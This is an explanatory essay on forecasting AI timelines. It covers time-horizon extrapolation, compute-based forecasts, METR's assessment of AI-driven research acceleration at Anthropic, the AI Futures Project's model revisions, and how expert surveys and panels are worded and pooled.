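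Companies can also widen the gap by training on work that resembles the tests. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only about six tasks that take people two to four hours, mostly from cybersecurity contests. A company that trained its model on such contests could lengthen the model's horizon without making it much better at anything else. This needn't involve cheating. A few public machine-learning problems accounted for almost five hours of Opus 4.6's 12-hour estimate, compared with 7 hours on private tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores were genuine, since the model is especially good at that type of problem.

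### Forecasts from computing power

Before researchers measured time horizons, forecasters often extrapolated the computing power used to train AI. The best-known example is the 2020 "biological anchors" report by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy and now at METR. She forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

She first asked how much computation training such a system would take with the methods of 2020. Her lowest and highest anchors were based on a growing human brain and on the whole of evolution, and Davidson later borrowed both. She gave most weight to estimates in between, for training a neural network that does about as much computation as a brain. Then she estimated when a company could afford the training, given cheaper hardware, bigger budgets and more efficient algorithms. Her median estimate was around 2050.

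Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress was the weak point of her forecast. She relied on essentially one study, the OpenAI one that Davidson also used, which found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress in general, with a halving every two to three years. Epoch AI later estimated a halving time of about eight months for language models.

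A simplified calculation shows how much the rate of algorithmic progress matters. Suppose AI in 2020 was 30 doublings of computing power short of the target. If hardware prices halve every 2.5 years, budgets double every two years and the computation needed halves every 2.5 years, these add up to 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.3 doublings a year, and AI reaches the target in 23 years, in 2043. If the computation needed halves every eight months instead, the total is 2.4 doublings a year and the date is 2032. A forecaster who used the 16 months from OpenAI's study without adjustment would have predicted 2038, which is still too late.

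By comparison, making the target a thousand times larger adds ten doublings, which take about eight years at the slower pace and four at the faster one. One growth rate therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of brains or evolution as anchors, which people argued about a great deal.

Cotra moved her median to about 2040 in 2022, mostly after more thought and discussion. She changed several assumptions, which raises the suspicion that the original ones were influenced by which answer would sound respectable. A model with this many inputs always leaves room for such influence. The lack of other studies is a fair defence of her figure for algorithms, but not of her other assumptions.

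Extrapolating a time horizon doesn't require guessing how much computation AGI needs, but it still assumes that the inputs will keep growing. Todd notes that Mythos costs about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it is much larger, and companies can't repeat an increase like that every few months. Training by trial and error, which reasoning models rely on, may also have been easy to expand while it was a small part of the computing budget. Once it is a large part, it can grow only as fast as the budget.

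Suppose the horizon doubles every four months until December 2026 and every seven months after that. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, AI would reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in September 2027, four months later than if it kept doubling every four months. It would reach a one-year horizon in October 2029 instead of August 2028, a delay of 14 months. Forecasts of more distant targets depend more on what happens to the inputs, including whether AI speeds up the research.

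## Updating when AI speeds up AI research

Anyone who extends a trend assumes that its causes will continue unchanged. Human researchers drove most past progress in AI, but AI now does part of their work. If better AI makes research faster, the next improvement comes sooner and makes research faster still, so the pace of progress depends on how capable AI already is.

### The feedback loop

Suppose the time horizon must double eight more times to reach some target, and the next doubling will take four months. At a steady pace, the target is 32 months away. If AI's help makes each doubling take 10% less time than the one before, the target is 23 months away. But research also gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. If each doubling takes 10% longer than the one before, the target is 46 months away.

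In the fast case, even an unlimited number of doublings would take only 40 months. No real process can continue like that, but this one might last long enough to reach AGI. Forecasters call this process a software-only singularity if AI's help more than offsets the growing difficulty of research, even without more chips.

Older data can't show which case applies, because AI contributed little to AI research until recently. Forecasters also risk counting AI's contribution twice. If AI's help is part of why time horizons now double every four months, a forecaster who extends that trend has already included some of the speedup and should add only the further speedup she expects.

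Forecasters should distinguish labor uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the work of researchers and engineers, from research acceleration, the factor by which AI progress as a whole runs faster than before. Labor uplift is the larger number because a programmer who writes code five times as fast still has to wait for her experiments to finish.

Most of the early evidence was about labor, and the estimates varied widely. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced its Mythos model, estimated the speedup in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times.

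### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, tried to measure research acceleration directly. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two to three full-time staff working at Anthropic between August 12 and late October. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

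METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| AECI, Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
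| AECI under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR also guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI, but called this guess substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the first burst of faster progress in late 2025.

One alternative explanation was a bigger training budget, which *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had suggested as a reason for Mythos's high scores. After seeing Anthropic's figures, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

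Alternatively, Anthropic may have been late to a speedup that OpenAI had already been through. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist observed in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024, that the ECI trend became about twice as steep in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Almost all of that change came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's trend steepened by a similar factor only in late 2025. Large-scale trial-and-error training in reasoning could therefore have caused both changes.

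This would help explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes every developer, since the earlier pace then already reflects OpenAI's faster growth. METR offers two other explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR's 80% guess is about why progress was still fast in October 2026, not why it first sped up, but the public can't see most of its reasons. On the public data alone, nostalgebraist's explanation is still a serious possibility.

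The shape of the curve is also open to dispute. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's public graph and found that it was fitted quite well by a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that one could argue from public models alone for a jump with no lasting change in pace. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models make that explanation much harder to believe.

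### From doubled progress to a tenfold labor uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) estimated how much faster in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Cotra treats AI capability as the product of training compute and the efficiency of the methods that use it. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to supply all the extra progress. Suppose compute and methods each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four while compute still contributes one, methods must contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast. If compute had contributed only half as much as methods, the required multiple would be 2.5. She uses a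 range of two to three because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Next she assumes that labor and computing power for experiments matter equally in the search for better methods. She uses a Cobb–Douglas formula, in which the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labor times the square root of compute. If compute stays the same, AI therefore has to multiply labor by four to double the rate at which methods improve, and by nine to triple it.

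The last assumption is that ideas get harder to find. At the old pace, growth in staff and computing budgets offset this. At twice the pace, researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, but the human workforce still grows at about its old rate. AI therefore has to provide a larger and larger uplift to keep progress at the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months the uplift might need to be about tenfold, though substantially more or less is plausible.

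She means that each researcher works as if ten days passed inside the company for every day outside it. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would have to divide up and coordinate the work.

The answer depends heavily on the starting figure. The table below repeats her first two steps for different values of the overall acceleration. It attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI on a logarithmic scale, so a doubling becomes 2^0.8, or about 1.7, and assumes that compute and methods previously contributed equally. It doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find.

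| Overall acceleration | Part due to AI | Labor uplift required |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 15 |

The uplift varies by a factor of almost seven across the values in the first column, even though METR either estimated each value or said it would not be surprised by it. The equal weighting of labor and compute matters about as much. For a doubled pace, the required uplift is 6.2 with equal weights, 3.7 if labor has a weight of 0.7, and 21 if labor has a weight of 0.3.

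Cotra notes that her figure of ten is surprisingly close to informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their uplift from internal models at about 12. These reports are weak confirmation. In May, METR (2026) had judged that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff gave little evidence about overall risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

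### How the AI Futures Project revised its model

On November 10, five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project published new forecasts. Lifland and colleagues combined METR's two main figures and estimated that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as in the past. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the group's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

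The AI Futures Model simulates the feedback loop many times, with different assumptions about the unknowns. One unknown is how much more capable AI must become to be an Automated Coder, which could replace a company's whole coding staff. By August, Lifland and colleagues preferred to estimate this from coding uplift. They subtract one from the uplift, since an uplift of one means no speedup, and estimate how long the remainder takes to double. An uplift of 1.5 would become 2, then 3, then 5. They extend this trend until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder. The model also includes research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and interpreting the results.

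For the November forecast, the group kept the model unchanged but discarded every simulated future that did not match a speedup of 1.7. It then compared the remaining futures with several simpler calculations of when a Superhuman AI Researcher, which automates all AI research, would arrive.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) | The August model is right about how the loop works |
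| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 | Progress stays fast but AI doesn't speed it up further |
| Uplift gained per point of the ECI | July or December 2027 | Each extra point keeps adding more uplift than the last |
| Anthropic's figures on how many tasks it automates | Late 2027 | The recent rate of automation continues |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 | A software-only singularity occurs |
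| Staff reports of labor uplift | Mid-2028 | The reports are accurate and uplift grows exponentially |

When the group also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the simulated futures gave later dates because the speedup had to rise to 1.7 more gradually. After considering everything together, all the forecasters thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at only 50%.

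Discarding the futures that don't match is a way of applying Bayes' rule. Out of 10,000 simulated futures from Kokotajlo's August model, fewer than 400 would have had a speedup of at least 1.7. The new forecast therefore comes from the extremes of the old one, where the results depend most on assumptions the group had little reason to check. The method also treats the 1.7 figure as certain, although METR did not.

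More seriously, a surprise this large may mean that the model itself is wrong. If AI sped up research for a reason the model leaves out, the surviving futures match the number for the wrong reasons and may not predict the next year correctly. In the typical surviving future, for example, AI's research taste had already matched that of a median researcher by September 2026. That would be remarkable, and direct tests of AI's research taste give conflicting results on whether it happened.

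Lifland and colleagues looked for the error in both the model's settings and its structure, but they called this work highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain mistakes, though they doubted that any would overturn the main result.

The simpler methods give some protection against a fault in the main model, and most of them also point to 2027. But they share much of their evidence. Three rely on Anthropic's reports about its own work or on its staff's estimates. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who found that Anthropic's automation figures, if extrapolated, imply that its research will be almost fully automated by the end of 2027, "lining up with other methods". Todd used the same figures as the AI Futures Project, so his result isn't independent confirmation.

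The group calculated that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Yet Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) report in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress in AI was running at only about 75% of that scenario's pace in July. Perhaps AI helps researchers more at a given level of ability than the scenario assumed, or METR's figure is too high.

### Tests of AI as an AI researcher

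A Superhuman AI Researcher has to find new ideas as well as carry out other people's, and AI has done badly when asked to do this alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) describes a test in which two models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. Neither came close. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method. In a smaller study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues had AI agents do all the engineering on two unpublished research questions. The researchers who had done the original work rejected both results.

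These failures are much better evidence against fully automated research than against a doubled pace. A company can speed up a lot if AI writes the code and runs the experiments while people supply the ideas. METR's own findings are consistent with this. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, the Associated Press journalists Chan and Huamani (2026) quote METR's view that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of model training. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they had seen "signs of life" suggesting such contributions might come soon.

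OpenAI's figures also show rapid improvement. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), the company reported that its agents were completing more of the research tasks handed to them than in the spring, but still failed at many. Such agents can save their users a lot of time but can't replace them. The trend may be steeper or flatter than it looks, because people may hand over harder tasks as the agents improve.

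The evidence conflicts most on research taste. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, and even the best model agreed with experts less often than people would.

Jaffe and Sherburn found nearly the opposite in *TasteVal* (October 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks, a fixed coding agent ran them, and Claude drew the conclusions. Claude used computing power more efficiently than the human experts who attempted the same tasks.

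Both results can be right. In *TasteVal*, the model could learn from each experiment before choosing the next, whereas *TASTE* asked for a judgment of a whole project before anyone had done it. AI may have become very good at choosing the next experiment but not at judging projects in advance. If so, companies can expect faster progress on problems they have already chosen, but will still depend on people to decide which problems are worth the effort.

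### Scarce computing power and harder ideas

Even AI systems that excel at research would need computing power for their experiments. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that compute is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, although better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities.

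How tightly compute limits progress depends on whether labor can substitute for it. In Cotra's formula, labor can replace compute up to a point, since researchers with more time can plan better experiments and waste fewer. Ten times the labor makes methods improve 3.2 times as fast, and a hundred times the labor makes them improve ten times as fast. If half of research time is instead spent waiting for experiments that nobody can shorten, and the other half is people's work, then doing that work ten times faster speeds up research by a factor of 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or 1.8. Infinitely fast work would only double the speed of research.

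Chan and Huamani report that METR found no bottlenecks that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. *TasteVal* gives some reason to agree, because an AI that gets the same result from less computation eases the shortage of computing power. But finding no bottleneck at twice the old pace is weak evidence about whether one would appear at five or ten times the old pace.

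Even with enough compute, an acceleration could also end because research gets harder. On Cotra's assumptions, if the uplift from AI stopped growing, progress would gradually slow towards its old pace. A forecaster who expects the loop to keep accelerating therefore has to expect AI's contribution to grow faster than the problems get harder, and one year of data from one company can't show that it will.

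### If companies slow down on purpose

The November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so an overall forecast also has to account for the chance of one. Suppose someone thinks a serious slowdown is 25% likely, and that a Superhuman AI Researcher has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 without one and a 10% chance with one. Their overall probability is (0.75 × 60%) + (0.25 × 10%), or 47.5%.

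Evidence of acceleration can change both parts of this sum. METR's report might raise the first figure from 60% to 70% but also worry governments and companies enough to raise the chance of a slowdown from 25% to 40%. The overall probability of seeing the result by 2027 would then fall slightly, to 46%, even though the forecaster had become more convinced that AI is progressing fast.

Some announced delays slow AI progress very little. On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. If everyone stopped all AI work for six weeks, every forecast date would move later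 by about six weeks. But Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, and its competitors can carry on. A forecaster should ask how much research a delay stops, and at how many companies.

### Moving on evidence that nobody else can inspect

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. It told METR it was protecting information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could say that it had seen key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, but not what they showed. Outsiders are therefore relying mostly on METR's judgment.

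That judgment is still evidence, and its strength depends on how likely METR was to reach the same conclusion even if it were false. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, which METR mostly used for data analysis. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague had reviewed this person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticized redactions.

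According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Because the conclusion seems to have surprised the evaluators, it is less likely to be wishful thinking. Mowshowitz revised his own forecast only slightly, because he had already believed the companies' reports that AI was speeding up their work.

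Anthropic's own incentives are harder to judge, because a company about to sell shares might want to seem fast, while one that has promised precautions at a certain speed might want to seem slower. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document made this claim less confidently, and that METR calculated from its figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In this case at least, the public statement erred towards a low estimate of the speedup, so exaggeration by Anthropic is not the most obvious worry.

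There are better reasons for holding back. METR would not have been surprised by an acceleration of 1.3, and much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, even by those who saw it. An outsider who relies on METR shouldn't be more certain than METR is.

Suppose METR was ten times as likely to report what it did if AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of at least 1.7 as if it isn't. Someone who initially gave that speedup a 4% chance, slightly above the figure from Kokotajlo's August model, should move to 29%. Someone who began at 15%, because they thought such models often leave something out, should move to 64%. If both give a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 a 70% chance with that speedup and a 15% chance without it, their forecasts rise from 17% to 31% and from 23% to 50%, respectively. These are large revisions for one report, but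 treating the speedup as certain would raise both forecasts further, to 70%.

A ratio of ten is probably too high, since nostalgebraist's explanation could account for much of the public evidence. With a ratio of three, the same two people would end at 21% and 34%. A forecaster should update separately on the staff reports and Anthropic's automation figures only if she can say what they add to an assessment that drew on the same company's data.

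Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic's evidence. Without that evidence, outsiders will have to test the conclusion against what happens next. If Anthropic was simply late to reasoning models, its pace should settle at about twice the old rate. If AI is driving the speedup, the pace should keep rising during 2027, and other companies should speed up as their own systems reach a similar level. Evidence from Anthropic's public models may come slowly, because Amodei has also paused the general release of new frontier models until the company's misuse filters improve.

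## What surveys and expert panels expect

Outsiders can't check most of what METR saw at Anthropic, so many of them rely on surveys of experts. The survey dates of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (AI Impacts) and 2050 for AGI (LEAP) are about twenty years later than the dates some leaders of AI companies give. The people who give these dates know different things and have different reasons to sound bold or cautious, but much of the spread comes from the wording of the survey questions and the methods used to combine the answers.

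### From three numbers to a curve

AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. Half of the respondents estimate how many years it will take for the chance of reaching a milestone to be 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimate how likely the milestone is within three periods, which are 10, 20 and 40 years for high-level machine intelligence.

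AI Impacts then fits a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's numbers and averages the resulting probabilities for each year. The 2023 result for high-level machine intelligence combines 1,714 sets of answers, according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) tests each of these steps. A gamma curve has only two adjustable settings, so it usually can't pass through three points. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the probability on the fitted curve was 99.98%. However, the pooled result hardly changed when Adamczewski used curves that pass through all three points exactly.

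The method of pooling forecasts matters much more. Suppose five researchers give AGI by 2040 chances of 1%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 90%. The mean is 32% and the median is 5%. For AGI by 2100 they give 5%, 70%, 95%, 100% and 100%, so the mean is 74% and the median is 95%. The mean therefore gives both early and very late arrival a higher probability than the median does. Adamczewski found the same pattern for every milestone he compared.

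Some statisticians prefer to average odds, using the geometric mean. If two people say 1% and 10%, this gives 3.2%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the result drops to 1.0%, while the ordinary mean barely moves, from 5.5% to 5.1%. But with this method a single answer of 0% or 100% can decide the result, and many respondents gave such answers. Extreme answers also distort the average when people forecast in years. A few people gave such large numbers that the mean wait for a 50% chance of full automation of labor was about 784,000 years, compared with a median of 70.

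The table shows how far Adamczewski's preferred choices moved the 2023 results.

| Questions and pooling method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labor, mean | 2051 | 2110 (2116 in the original paper) | 2843 |
| Both questions together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The year 2843 results from averaging respondents' probabilities. If a quarter of respondents think full automation is many centuries away, the average can't pass 75% until that group's probabilities start to rise, even if everyone else is certain.

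Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is the better choice, but he is much surer that surveys should show how far experts disagree. On his combined curve the chance by 2048 is 20%, but the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 1% to 60%. For full automation of labor by 2100, one large group of respondents gave a chance close to 0% and another gave one close to 100%, so a pooled figure near 50% for such a year matches hardly anyone's opinion.

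### Four ways to ask

AI Impacts assigned the different wordings at random, so the groups of researchers who saw each one should have held similar views, but their answers differed widely.

| Question in 2023 | Median answer | As a date |
|---|---|---|
| How many years until high-level machine intelligence is 50% likely? | 20 years | 50% by 2043 |
| How likely is high-level machine intelligence within 40 years? | 50% | 50% by 2063 |
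| How many years until full automation of labor is 50% likely? | 70 years | 50% by 2093 |
| How likely is full automation of labor within 50 years? | 10% | 10% by 2073 |

Asking for a probability instead of a number of years made the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence two decades later. Narrower questions showed the same effect. When AI Impacts asked how likely it was that AI could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043, the median answer was 50%. Among respondents asked instead for the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

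These differences suggest that many researchers have no settled probability in mind and work one out when asked. Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion on the subject "undefined or unstable".

He still wants a single headline figure that combines tasks and occupations, because readers will remember only one number. Of the 20 articles he looked at that cited the 2023 survey, seven reported a date for at least one of the two milestones, and six of those gave only the earlier date, for high-level machine intelligence. Combining the questions would stop people from picking the date they like. But the respondents evidently understood the two questions differently, so the combined date of 2073 may not be a good answer to either.

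### The AI Impacts series

AI Impacts has run the survey four times. These are the pooled dates for a 50% chance in the first three:

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median answer in 2016 was 100 years until full automation of labor. The closest match in 2023 is the 70-year answer in the table of wordings, so the expected date moved from 2116 to 2093.

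AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reported that the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence had fallen from 45 years in 2016 to 37 years. Because six years had passed between the two surveys, the forecast date itself had moved only a year or two earlier, over a period in which OpenAI built GPT-2 and GPT-3.

After changing little in the previous six years, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier in the roughly 14 months between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys. The date for full automation of labor moved 48 years earlier. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and probably made many researchers think seriously about a question they had rarely considered. It seems unlikely that those 14 months held many times more news about AI than the previous six years. AI Impacts also invited authors from more conferences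 and journals in 2023, so some of the change may come from asking different people.

The fourth survey collected answers from 1,580 researchers in December 2024. AI Impacts published the report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, 21 months later, in September 2026. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows more than thirtyfold in 21 months. So although the results are a good record of what researchers thought at the end of 2024, they are a poor guide to what those researchers would say now.

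### The LEAP panel

LEAP can track changes of mind better because it asks a standing panel new questions every month. Its superforecasters qualified through their accuracy in an earlier geopolitical tournament or on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. In the first three waves, panelists spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and explained their reasoning in writing, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

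The AGI question in Wave 8, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, was when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Experts and superforecasters both gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. On the same assumption, experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, which implies overall chances of roughly 20% and 60%.

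In the same wave, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040. The scale puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. While 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, 15% rose by more than one point and 11% fell by more than one point. A change within one point could still be substantial, since one point separates credit cards from electricity. The question is also about AI's importance, so stable answers don't show that panelists kept their AGI dates.

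On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI will reach level 9 or 10 by 2040, much higher than the 20% for AGI by 2039. Perhaps they think AI could matter as much as agriculture without meeting LEAP's strict definition of AGI. But the 35% is based on means and the 20% on medians, and a few panelists with very high probabilities would raise only the mean.

A question from the first wave drew more criticism. It described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress 28%. A commenter pointed out that panelists had instead forecast what share of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, and the institute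 later corrected its description.

If a panelist expects an average of 23% of colleagues to choose "rapid", the chance they give to a majority choosing it could be anywhere from zero to about 46%. A panelist who is certain that the share will be 23% gives a majority no chance. Another might think there is a 23% chance that everybody will choose "rapid" and that otherwise nobody will, which gives a majority a 23% chance. The AGI question avoids this problem by asking directly how likely a majority is, although panelists still have to guess how quickly their colleagues will be convinced.

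LEAP publishes its forecasts within weeks, but they can already be out of date by then. In Wave 4, which closed on December 20, 2025, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the institute published *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, GPT-5.2 had scored 33%, matching the forecast for the end of 2030. The set had only 15 problems, and earlier models had already solved three between them, so GPT-5.2's five correct answers were a smaller jump in ability than they appear.

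Much the same happened in Wave 8. The median expert predicted that the record time horizon at 80% success would be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. The preview of Mythos reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. For a horizon of eight hours, the median date was 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters. Growing from 3.1 to eight hours takes 1.4 doublings, so the horizon would reach eight hours in October 2026 if it doubles every four months and in February 2027 if it doubles every seven. The experts must have expected a sharp slowdown, or else hadn't looked closely at the trend. They also gave their date of 2050 for AGI before the mathematical results of the autumn and METR's report on Anthropic came out.

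### Company leaders and other forecasters

Amodei wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. That is an early date he thought possible, so comparing it with LEAP's median would repeat the mistake newspapers made with *AI 2027*. The same applies to the headline on Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026), which says that experts think superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year", because someone who gives that a 5% chance could agree.

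*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, gave a 60% chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. The paper sets this beside a forecast from August 2025, in which experts and superforecasters gave an 8–20% chance that effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The two forecasts are about different events and were made nine months apart, so they can't be compared exactly. Still, an AI that can build its successor should speed up progress a great deal, so it would be hard to hold both views at once.

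The disagreement isn't simply between companies and universities. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) think AI may automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. The paper's co-authors include Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as well as the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

People who choose to take part in AI forecasting also give early dates. Epoch AI describes a group that forecast AI progress for 2025. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. About three quarters had some experience in AI, mostly five years or less. About a year earlier, AI Impacts' respondents had given 2047 for the same milestone. Some of the 17-year gap may reflect the year of AI progress in between, but most of it probably comes from differences in who answered.

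The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked about methods instead of dates in a survey for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Someone can believe that a new idea is necessary and still expect it within five years, so this result does not by itself imply that AGI is far off, though people often quote it that way. The term "current approaches" is also unclear. Reasoning models were only a few months old at the time, and some respondents may have seen them as scaling and others as a new method.

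### How much weight to give the answers

AI researchers know what has recently worked and failed in the laboratory, which helps them forecast the next year or two. Nobody gets much practice at forecasting twenty years ahead, because the feedback comes too late. Superforecasters have good track records, but mostly on geopolitical questions that were settled fairly soon. In Wave 4 of LEAP, when the two groups disagreed, experts tended to expect more progress than superforecasters. In Wave 8, superforecasters gave earlier dates than experts for both AGI and eight-hour tasks. There is no clear sign that AI expertise leads people to a particular date.

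Most researchers AI Impacts invites to its surveys don't reply. A commenter on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, suspected that people who aren't worried about AI had been less likely to open the survey and would have answered differently. Grace and colleagues compared response rates and found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates. This comparison is useful but can't rule out the bias, because it covers known facts about people, such as where they work, and not their opinions about AGI. With a response rate of 15%, if respondents and nonrespondents differ even modestly in their opinions, the survey average is off by nearly the whole difference. For example, if respondents give an average probability of 50% and everyone else would have said 40%, the true average is 41.5%.

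Researchers also have reputations to protect. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) traces academics' caution to the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad name because it had promised too much. A professor who wrongly predicts AGI in 2030 may look foolish, but will probably have retired before a prediction of 2060 can be checked. The paper adds that it is now hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers are sure AI won't be able to do soon. Some say AI will surely surpass people at every cognitive task before long, yet they live as before. Survey respondents stake no money on their answers, so the answers may not match what they would bet on.

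Company leaders have an incentive to predict that artificial general intelligence will arrive soon, because an early date attracts investors and staff. That is a reason to discount their forecasts, but they also see unreleased models and plan their companies' research spending. Todd found that their recent forecasts were only slightly too early, so discounting them heavily because of their motives would have been a mistake.

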